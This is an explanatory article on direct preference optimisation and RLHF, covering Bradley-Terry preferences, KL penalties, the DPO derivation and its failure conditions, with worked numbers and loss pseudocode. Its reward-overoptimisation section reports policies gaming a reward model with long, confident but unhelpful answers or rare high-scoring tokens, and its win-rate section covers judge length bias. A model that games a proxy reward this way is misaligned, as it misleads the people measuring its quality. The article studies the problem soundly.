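# Direct preference optimisation and the supervised term on preferred answers

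## Preference pairs, reward models and the procedure DPO replaces

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements that one answer is better than another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind the first widely used chat assistants. RLHF trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. DPO trains the language model directly on the judgements, using a single loss function like an ordinary classifier's.

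Some recipes add a supervised loss on the preferred answer, because DPO on its own can make that answer less probable. The claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF and the argument for the extra loss both depend on ideas from RLHF, the older procedure.

### The probability of a response

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens already written. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, use this definition, which for a response of n tokens reads:

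π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The letter π stands for the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Here the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt.

The product of several hundred probabilities below one is too small to handle comfortably, so software adds their logarithms instead. For example, a response of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.25 has a probability of 0.09, and the natural logarithms (−0.69, −0.11, −0.22 and −1.39) add up to −2.41. Since no token can add a positive term, long responses have very low log-probabilities even when every token is likely. At 0.8 per token, a 300-token answer has a log-probability of about −67, or a probability near 10⁻²⁹. A very low probability therefore doesn't mean that an answer is bad, and preference training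 works with ratios between such probabilities.

Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of example answers. A developer starts from a pretrained model, which can only continue text, collects prompts with good answers, and minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of those answers. The NLL is the response's log-probability with the sign reversed, which is 2.41 for the four-token response above. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that pretraining uses the same loss. In fine-tuning, however, developers leave the prompt tokens out of the loss so that the model does not learn to predict users' questions. They also typically use a learning rate ten to a hundred times smaller.

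Supervised fine-tuning trains only on good examples. Raising the probability of one response must lower the probability of others, since the total is always one, but the loss does not determine which ones. A developer who wants the model to avoid a particular kind of answer needs data that marks such answers as worse.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Preference data is often easier to get than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov and colleagues note. In the standard procedure, the developer samples two responses to the same prompt from the fine-tuned model and asks an annotator which is better. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form a preference pair. In an example from Lambert, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply bluntly recommends practice and sleep, while the other first acknowledges the stress and then suggests a single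 practice run. The replies differ mainly in manner and neither is wrong, but an annotator who picks the second supplies information that would be hard to write down as a rule.

To turn choices into numbers, RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of an annotator preferring response y₁ to response y₂ depends on the two rewards in this way:

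P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between zero and one. If the rewards are 2 and 1, annotators prefer the first response 73% of the time, so the model allows for disagreement and error. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal rewards give 50%. Rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of reward for a prompt, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

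A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Developers commonly take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a single number. They then fit this network by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is:

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

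With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if they chose the other. The second case produces a larger gradient, so the pairs that the reward model scores in the wrong order change its parameters most. According to Lambert, developers usually make only one pass through the preference data at this stage to avoid overfitting.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift

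The last step of RLHF trains the policy to score well. The objective is to maximise the following quantity, averaged over prompts x and over responses y that the policy itself generates:

average of r(x, y) − beta × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is frozen and is normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which the policy also starts. The coefficient beta sets how strongly the objective penalises the policy for departing from the reference model.

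KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It can be estimated by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's probability for each response. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it is not symmetric. In a toy case with two possible answers, A and B, the divergence is 0.64 if the reference model gives each answer 50% and the policy moves to 99% for A. It is 1.61 if the reference model gives B only 1% and the policy raises it to 50%. The divergence is therefore larger when the policy promotes an answer the reference model almost never gave than when it abandons one the reference model often gave.

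Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In practice, developers subtract the penalty from each response's reward, so the reward used in training is r(x, y) minus beta times the log of the probability ratio. This can change which response scores higher. If beta is 0.1, a response with a reward of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 15 ends up with 0.5, while one with a reward of 1.2 and a log-ratio of 2 ends up with 1.0.

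The policy generates text by picking discrete tokens, and a gradient cannot pass from the score back through those picks to the policy's parameters. This step therefore needs reinforcement learning, which samples responses, scores them, and makes the better ones more probable. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

In PPO, the policy must generate complete responses for every batch of prompts, and this sampling accounts for much of the computation during training. The developer also has to run the reward model, the reference model and a value function alongside the policy. The value function is a network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between the reward obtained and this prediction is the advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Liu and colleagues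 note that the value function adds to the memory and computation required, and several newer algorithms omit it.

PPO also limits the size of each update. It compares a token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and stops rewarding further movement once that ratio leaves a narrow band. With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push after its probability has grown by more than a fifth. Lambert says that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps per batch, after which the policy must generate new responses. The band limits movement between batches, while the KL penalty limits total drift from the starting point. A developer has to choose the band, the strength of the KL penalty, the number of steps per batch and how to train the value function, and a poor choice in any of them can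 spoil a run.

### Reward overoptimisation

Even a well-tuned run optimises only an estimate of quality. Reward overoptimisation occurs when further training against the reward model raises its score but lowers the quality that the score is supposed to measure. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on the training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task. Under overoptimisation, the policy does get better at earning the reward, for instance by giving long, confident but unhelpful answers or by repeating rare tokens that happen to score well.

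Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in a synthetic setting, since human labels in the necessary numbers would have cost too much. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human annotators and supplied the "gold" score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted the curve

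gold score = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. A larger reward model had a smaller b, so its peak came later and higher.

Their result on the KL penalty fits the standard account less well. In their runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. It does not show that beta is useless, but it is a reason not to treat the penalty as a cure.

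How far a policy can safely move also depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a rule for this from a simplified model in which the policy selects among responses with normally distributed rewards. The attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles that logarithm, so by this rule it supports about twice the divergence and about 40% more gain. The formula fitted closely, with R² between 97% and 99%, in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Those experiments used best-of-N sampling (generate several responses, keep the one with the highest score) and direct reweighting of the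 policy's responses, so applying the rule to PPO requires assuming that it also holds there.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same form of curve to DPO and related methods, using win rates instead of the gold score.

### Win rates and the bias towards length

If the reward model's score can rise while quality falls, researchers need another way to tell whether training worked. They usually measure the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed opponent's. The judges may be people, as in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Human votes are slow and expensive to collect during development, so most papers use a language model as the judge.

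AlpacaEval is a common version, in which the tested model and a baseline model both respond to 805 instructions. In the version that *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. The judge receives the two answers to each instruction in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model compared with itself scores 50%.

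LLM judges favour long answers. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a test for this bias, which is to lengthen an answer without adding information and see whether the verdict changes. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise, its win rate against its own standard answers fell to 22.9%; when they asked the same model for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports a prompt that raised GPT-4's win rate from 50% to 70.16%. It also finds that DPO's real gains in human preference look bigger on AlpacaEval because the trained model writes longer answers.

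Dubois and colleagues correct for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. After the correction, the model whose win rate had swung between 22.9% and 64.3% moved only between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Many papers now report both the raw and the corrected figures, including *SP^2DPO* (2026), which presents a variant of DPO. The correction is a statistical estimate, and a longer answer sometimes wins because it contains more of what the user needed. The designers of AlpacaEval also found similar biases in human judges. A difference of a few points in raw win rate between two training methods may reflect little more than a difference in length.

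DPO removes the separately fitted reward model and the reinforcement learning stage from this procedure, including the value function and sampling during training. As Rafailov and colleagues designed it, DPO keeps the preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry model and the reference model with its coefficient beta, and trains the policy on a fixed set of pairs with one classification loss.

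## The DPO objective and the assumptions behind it

PPO approaches the maximum of RLHF's KL-penalised objective step by step. The objective also has an exact analytical solution, and Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from it.

### From the penalised objective to a loss on pairs

Take any reward function r, and write π_ref for the reference model. The policy that maximises the objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / beta ) / Z(x)

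Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / beta ) over every possible response to the prompt. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that no other policy does better, solve this formula for r and put the result into the objective. For any policy π, the objective then becomes

beta × log Z(x) − beta × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective reaches its maximum when the divergence is zero, at π = π*.

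The optimal policy is the reference model with each response reweighted according to its reward. Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 0. With beta at 1, the weighted values are 1.36, 2.22 and 0.20, Z is 3.78, and the optimal probabilities are 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Halving beta changes these probabilities to 0.18, 0.81 and 0.01, because a weaker penalty gives the rewards more influence.

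The formula is no use for training as it stands, since Z(x) runs over every possible text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 300 tokens, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even an estimate of Z(x) is expensive. They therefore solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = beta × log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + beta × log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in the reward difference that the Bradley-Terry model uses:

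r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = beta × log( π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − beta × log( π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) )

In the example, the log-ratios of A and B are −0.33 and 0.67. They differ by 1, exactly as the rewards do.

What remains is to fit the policy to the data. Nobody knows π*, so DPO puts the trainable policy π in its place and fits it by maximum likelihood. For one pair the loss is

−log σ( beta × log( π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) − beta × log( π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) )

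This is the loss that RLHF uses to fit its reward model, except that beta times the log-ratio replaces the reward model's score and is therefore called the implicit reward. The difference inside σ is the margin, and gradient descent on the loss widens it. When annotators rank more than two responses, the same derivation works with the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry to rankings.

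### Equivalent rewards and the implicit reward

A reward model can give any score to any response, but DPO's implicit reward is constrained because the policy's probabilities must add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, despite this constraint, DPO can represent any preferences that a reward model can.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x). For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt and 10 to the reward of every response to another produces an equivalent reward function. The predicted preferences stay the same because they depend only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. The optimal policy also stays the same because the added constant multiplies every response's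 weight and the normaliser Z(x) by the same factor.

Theorem 1 of their paper is that, under mild assumptions, every set of equivalent rewards contains one that equals beta × log(π / π_ref) for some policy π. The proof is to subtract beta × log Z(x) from the original reward. In the example, this lowers all three rewards by 1.33, from 1, 2 and 0 to −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33, which are the implicit rewards of the optimal policy. The implicit reward can therefore represent the same preferences as an unrestricted reward function.

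Rafailov and colleagues show that omitting the subtracted term in PPO doesn't change the optimum but can make the gradient noisy, so PPO needs a learned value function or another baseline to compensate. DPO's implicit reward already includes the correction.

An implicit reward of zero means only that the policy and the reference model give a response the same probability, so it does not indicate how good the response is. Implicit rewards can rank answers to the same prompt, but they cannot be used to compare the quality of answers to different prompts.

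*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) classes DPO as a reward-free method. The label is accurate in that DPO trains no separate reward model and nothing scores the policy's own output during training. But the policy and the reference model together define a reward for every possible response, which anyone with both models can compute. DPO fits this reward to the preference pairs by the same criterion that RLHF uses to fit its reward model, and the reward can likewise be wrong for responses unlike those in the data.

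DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy under four ideal conditions, none of which real training fully meets. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy must be able to represent any distribution over responses, the preference pairs must cover the relevant responses, and there must be enough pairs to determine the rewards.

### When preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when annotators unanimously prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward. This drives the probability of the losing response to zero, whatever the value of beta.

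The penalty weakens well before preferences become unanimous. At the optimum, the policy's odds between two responses equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the annotators' preference odds raised to the power 1/beta. With beta at 0.1, an 80% preference (odds of 4 to 1) multiplies the reference model's odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million. A 99% preference multiplies them by about 10²⁰.

Small samples make preferences look more unanimous than they are. If 80% of annotators would prefer one response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. Some public datasets have only one label per pair, so every preference in them looks unanimous. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that the policy minimising the DPO loss on such data does not depend on the reference model, for any beta. In practice, DPO policies still resemble their reference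 models, which Hu and colleagues attribute to implicit constraints on training, such as stopping before the loss reaches its minimum.

RLHF uses the same Bradley-Terry model, and Azar and colleagues accept that in principle it has the same weakness. They expect RLHF to be more robust in practice because its reward model underfits the data. Developers regularise the reward model, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still partly constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. Stopping training early can provide similar protection, but the result then depends on when the developer stops as well as on beta.

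Azar and colleagues' own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that a response beats another one from the distribution that supplied the data. This reward cannot exceed one, so the KL penalty always has something finite to work against. For one pair, the IPO loss is

( log( π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) − log( π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) − 1 / (2 × beta) )²

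With beta at 0.1, IPO's target for the difference between the log-ratios is 5. If there are only two possible responses, even a unanimous preference multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the preferred one by e⁵, or about 148. The DPO loss keeps falling as the difference grows, whereas the IPO loss rises again once the difference passes the target.

IPO does not assume that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, but it requires both responses in each pair to come independently from the same distribution. Its objective also differs from that of standard RLHF, because it maximises an average probability of winning. Azar and colleagues tested it on toy problems with a few possible actions, and the results support the theory but leave open how much it matters for a language model.

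IPO also fails to reproduce the spread of opinion among annotators. Hu and colleagues set up a problem with three responses whose ideal probabilities, in proportion to human preference, were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When they trained with beta close to zero, both DPO and IPO put all the probability on the top response.

Hu and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if DPO or IPO improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor, it must also move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model was ideal. The exact optimum of RLHF behaves the same way. For example, if the reference model already gives the three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reweighting formula with beta at 1 changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This shift is harmful if the developer wants the model to reflect the range of preferences, but not if they want it to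 give the most popular answer.

Preferences can also violate the Bradley-Terry model even when they are far from unanimous. Under the model, log-odds add up. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each preference has log-odds of 1, so A over C must have log-odds of 2, which means annotators prefer A to C 88% of the time. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure departures from this rule with a quantity they call triangle-curl. They add the log-odds round a loop of three responses (A over B, B over C, C over A), square the sum, and average over random triples. The result is zero exactly when some set of Bradley-Terry rewards fits the preferences.

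A consistent ranking can fail this test. If annotators prefer A to C only 73% of the time, the sum round the loop is 1 instead of 0. If they instead prefer C to A 73% of the time, the preferences are circular and the sum is 3. Wills and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently flexible model, the lowest loss DPO can reach exceeds the ideal by at most one twenty-fourth of the triangle-curl. With three equally likely responses, this bound is 0.009 for the consistent ranking and 0.083 for the circular one, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing. Mild departures from Bradley-Terry therefore add little to the loss, but a larger network does not remove that excess. Wills and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the excess loss, proportional to the triangle-curl, when the true and predicted preference probabilities both stay away from 0 and 1.

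RLHF has the same problem when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, since its reward model also gives each response a single score and fits the scores with the same loss. Azar and colleagues note that DPO and RLHF can have the same optimum even without an exact Bradley-Terry fit. The failure of Bradley-Terry is mainly an objection to the target that the two methods share, and it makes their results differ only through the reward model's imperfect fit.

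### When the policy cannot express the optimum

The closed-form optimum assumes that training can set the probability of every response to every prompt independently. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of many others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) works out what DPO does in that case.

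Each setting of the parameters produces one implicit reward function, and together these functions form a low-dimensional surface in the space of all reward functions. If the annotators' true reward lies on this surface, DPO recovers it and returns the same policy as RLHF. If not, DPO selects the reward function on the surface whose predicted preferences are closest to the annotators', as measured by a sum of KL divergences, one for each pair of responses, weighted by how often that pair occurs in the data. Two developers with the same model and the same annotators could therefore get different policies if they compared different pairs.

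Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reference model assigns each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ for A, e^−θ for B and 1 for C. Since B is the best response, θ should be negative. But suppose most comparisons are between A and C. Annotators prefer A in 73% of these, and the policy can fit that only by raising θ, which lowers the probability of B.

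Suppose beta is 1 and the labels match the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly. With 50 comparisons of A with C and five of each other pair, the DPO loss is lowest at θ = 0.40. The policy then gives A 47%, B 21% and C 32%, and the average reward falls from 1.00 under the reference model to 0.90. With ten comparisons of each pair, the loss is lowest at θ = −0.43, the policy gives B 48%, and the average reward rises to 1.17. RLHF's penalised objective, computed with the true rewards over the same one-parameter policies, is highest at θ close to −1, where the average reward is 1.42.

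In this example, the preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the reference model covers every response, and the optimisation is exact. More data of the same kind would not help, but a different mix of pairs would.

A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, however, and Gopalan and colleagues give RLHF an advantage by assuming that the reward model has learned the true reward. A reward model that could not represent the true reward would also fit the pairs by a weighted compromise, and PPO would then optimise a distorted score. Their result favours RLHF only where a reward model can represent the annotators' judgements better than the policy's log-ratios can.

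They also propose a fix, a DPO variant called AuxDPO. For a policy close to the reference model, RLHF's solution depends only on the part of the reward that parameter changes can act on. DPO tries to fit the rest of the reward as well, which can move the parameters in the wrong direction. AuxDPO gives each training response an adjustable offset to absorb the rest, with a penalty that keeps the offsets from absorbing anything else.

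They tested AuxDPO on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. The model answered 25% correctly before preference training. After training on pairs made from the same question set, it answered 47% correctly with DPO and 52% with AuxDPO. After training on a general preference dataset instead, the figures were 27% and 39%. These results suggest that DPO can be improved, but they are weaker evidence about the cause, because the offsets also change how strongly each pair affects training.

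Limits on training, like limits on the model, can break the equivalence. Hu and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF with the true reward can have different optima once the policy is constrained in any way, whether by its architecture, early stopping or weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). In a small test with three responses, the two methods produced almost identical policies without a penalty of this kind, and the policies moved further apart as the penalty increased.

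With one label per pair, only such constraints keep the policy near the reference model, but they also invalidate the proof that DPO solves the RLHF optimisation problem. Hu and colleagues accept that DPO often works well, but they argue that its success should be explained by how its loss behaves under realistic constraints, since the derivation no longer explains it.

### When the pairs leave responses uncovered

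The DPO loss depends only on responses that occur in the data. Each comparison constrains the ratio of the two responses' probabilities but not their combined probability. Assuming that PPO finds the exact optimum for its reward model, Xu and colleagues use this to prove that every policy RLHF can produce from a reward model with minimal loss also minimises the DPO loss. They also prove that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be produced by RLHF.

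The derivation of DPO already explains why RLHF's solutions are solutions for DPO. An optimal RLHF policy has an implicit reward equivalent to the reward model's score, so the two losses are equal. To show that DPO has further solutions, Xu and colleagues offer a counterexample with three possible answers. The reference model gives answers 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each and answer 3 a probability of zero. The data consist of one comparison, in which answer 1 beats answer 2. If a and b are the policy's probabilities for answers 1 and 2, the DPO loss is

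log( 1 + (b / a)^beta )

This loss reaches its minimum whenever b is zero and a is not. A policy that gives answer 1 a probability of 0.1 and answer 3 a probability of 0.9 therefore minimises the DPO loss. RLHF cannot produce this policy, because its optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer, and the reference model gives answer 3 a probability of zero.

This conclusion depends on the reference model's probability being zero. DPO's derivation divides by that probability and, as Hu and colleagues note, assumes that it is positive. A language model normally meets this condition because its softmax function gives every token a positive probability, however small.

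Suppose instead that the reference model assigns the three answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, that annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2 73% of the time, and that beta is 1. The DPO loss is then lowest when the margin between answers 1 and 2 is 1. Probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give that margin, and so do 0.073, 0.027 and 0.900, so the loss still does not determine the probability of answer 3.

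But the same data also leave RLHF unconstrained. Its reward model must score answer 1 one point above answer 2, but the score for answer 3 can be anything. With scores of 1, 0 and 0.5, the optimal policy is the moderate one. If answer 3 scores 5, the optimal policy produces it nine times out of ten. When every answer has a positive probability under the reference model, the two methods have the same set of solutions, so the strict separation disappears, but missing comparisons remain a problem for both.

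The two methods can still reach different solutions among these. In RLHF, PPO samples responses that are absent from the pairs, and the KL penalty applies to them directly. The DPO loss does not penalise a rise in the probability of such a response. Xu and colleagues tested this with eight prompts, eight possible responses and small neural networks. The reward model overrated some responses that were missing from the pairs, and DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept the probability of these responses low despite the faulty reward model, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

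The experiment is tiny, but it supports their concern better than the counterexample does, because the reference model gave that response a substantial probability. Covering every response would not guarantee a good result either. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the reference model gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, and DPO can still lower the average reward.

### How much data the guarantee needs

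With a finite set of pairs, DPO can only approximate the policy that the theory describes. Wills and colleagues bound the error, measured as the excess of the expected loss on new comparisons over the lowest possible loss. Their bound has four terms:

- an approximation term, which shrinks as the network grows
- the triangle-curl divided by 24
- a complexity term, which reflects how well the network can fit random labels and can increase with its size
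- a sampling term, which falls with the square root of the number of comparisons

A larger network can therefore reduce the approximation term while increasing the complexity term, and the theorem does not pick the best size.

Wills and colleagues use the excess loss to bound what they call contextual preference accuracy. This is the share of comparisons in which the policy, compared with the reference model, has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. It falls short of the best achievable accuracy by at most the square root of twice the excess loss.

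The resulting guarantee is loose. If the network's scores lie between −1 and 1, 100,000 comparisons leave a sampling term of 0.018 at 95% confidence. That term alone allows accuracy to fall 19 percentage points short of the best achievable. Ten million comparisons reduce this to six points. These are upper bounds, and the real shortfall may be much smaller, so a developer could not use them to decide how many labels to buy.

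The theorem also describes a simpler learner than a language model, a feed-forward network that scores a prompt and a response, with scores cut off at a fixed limit. Wills and colleagues assume that training finds the lowest possible loss on the data, although they allow for an imperfect minimum by adding its error to the bound. They exclude cases where the underlying preferences are unanimous, which worried Azar and colleagues. The bound doesn't favour RLHF over DPO, since a reward model has to learn from the same finite set of pairs.

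Even perfect contextual preference accuracy would not guarantee good answers. Wills and colleagues note that this accuracy depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, and that this ratio can move in the right direction while both responses become less probable.

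## Computing the loss from a chosen and a rejected response

The DPO loss for a preference pair depends on the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. Software can compute these four numbers without generating any text.

### One training step

The software joins the prompt to each response and runs both models over the two token sequences. At each position, it looks up the log-probability that the model gave to the next token in the sequence. It masks the prompt and any padding used to make the sequences in a batch equally long, leaving those tokens out of the sum. It then adds up the remaining terms to get the log-probability of the response. The sum includes the token that marks the end of the response, so training also affects when the policy stops writing.

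```
function response_logprob(model, prompt, response):
    tokens = prompt + response
    logp = log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it
    return sum of logp over the response tokens only

for each batch of preference pairs:
    pc = response_logprob(policy, prompt, chosen)
    pr = response_logprob(policy, prompt, rejected)
    rc = response_logprob(reference, prompt, chosen)     # constant
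    rr = response_logprob(reference, prompt, rejected)   # constant
    margin = beta * ((pc - rc) - (pr - rr))
    loss = batch average of -log(sigmoid(margin))
    change the policy's parameters to reduce loss
```

Suppose that beta is 0.1 and the two models return these values for one pair:

| Response | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (30 tokens) | −42 | −45 | 3 | 0.3 |
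| Rejected | −50 | −48 | −2 | −0.2 |

The margin is 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the implicit reward predicts that annotators prefer the chosen response 62% of the time. The loss is −log 0.622, or 0.474.

At the first step the policy is normally a copy of the reference model. Every log-ratio and margin is then zero, so the loss is −log 0.5 = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for every pair, whatever the data or beta. A run that starts at a clearly different value probably has a fault, such as the wrong reference checkpoint. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can also make two identical models return different numbers. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, lists dropout as disabled by default in both models.

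Masking the prompt does not affect the standard loss, because the prompt's tokens have the same log-probability in both sequences and would cancel in the margin. Any opening words that the two responses share cancel for the same reason. Masking does affect the implicit reward of a single response and versions of the loss that divide by length.

Truncation can do more damage. The Hugging Face trainer cuts sequences at 1,024 tokens by default and keeps the start. A response that runs past the limit loses its ending, including the end-of-sequence token, so the trainer computes the loss from incomplete text.

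### The gradient and its weight

Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

−beta × σ(−margin) × ( ∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x) )

This follows from the chain rule. The derivative of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m), and the reference model's terms disappear because they are constants. (The appendix of the DPO paper swaps the two responses in this formula, but the version in its main text is correct.) Gradient descent steps against the gradient, towards a higher log-probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. Both changes act on the same parameters, so the chosen response can still end up less probable.

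In the worked pair, the weight on the bracket is 0.1 × σ(−0.5) = 0.1 × 0.378, or about 0.038. The same weight applies to every token of both responses, so DPO has no separate signal for the sentence that made one answer better.

The factor σ(−margin) is the probability, under the implicit reward, of the wrong order. It starts at 0.5 for every pair. A pair with a margin of −2 has a factor of 0.88, and one with a margin of 2 has 0.12, so the misranked pair is weighted about seven times as heavily. At a margin of 5 the factor is 0.007, and the pair has almost no further effect. The drawback is that a mislabelled pair keeps a high weight for as long as the policy ranks its two responses correctly.

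Rafailov and colleagues report that training can collapse without this factor. Their comparison method simply raised the log-probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones. When they used it to train a model to summarise Reddit posts, the output was largely the word "when" repeated dozens of times. They left the method out of their main summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses were generally meaningless.

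The collapse happens because a log-probability has no lower limit, so with a constant weight, training can keep lowering the probability of rejected responses indefinitely. The reference model enters the gradient only through the factor, so removing the factor removes both the reference model and the tapering. The experiment therefore cannot show which of them prevents the collapse.

### What beta changes

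Beta converts a difference in log-ratios into a margin. In the worked pair that difference is 5, and other values of beta would give:

| Beta | Margin | Loss | σ(−margin) | Difference needed for a 95% predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.488 | 294 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.079 | 0.076 | 5.9 |

The smaller beta is, the further the policy must move from the reference model before a pair loses much of its weight. Beta also multiplies the whole gradient, but optimisers such as RMSprop and AdamW reduce the effect of this because they rescale gradients by their recent size. Losses from runs with different values of beta are not comparable.

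Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, with almost no tuning. The Hugging Face trainer also defaults to 0.1. Lambert says the best value depends on the model and the data. He also says DPO caught on only after developers discovered how low its learning rate had to be. Rafailov and colleagues and the Hugging Face trainer both use a learning rate of one millionth.

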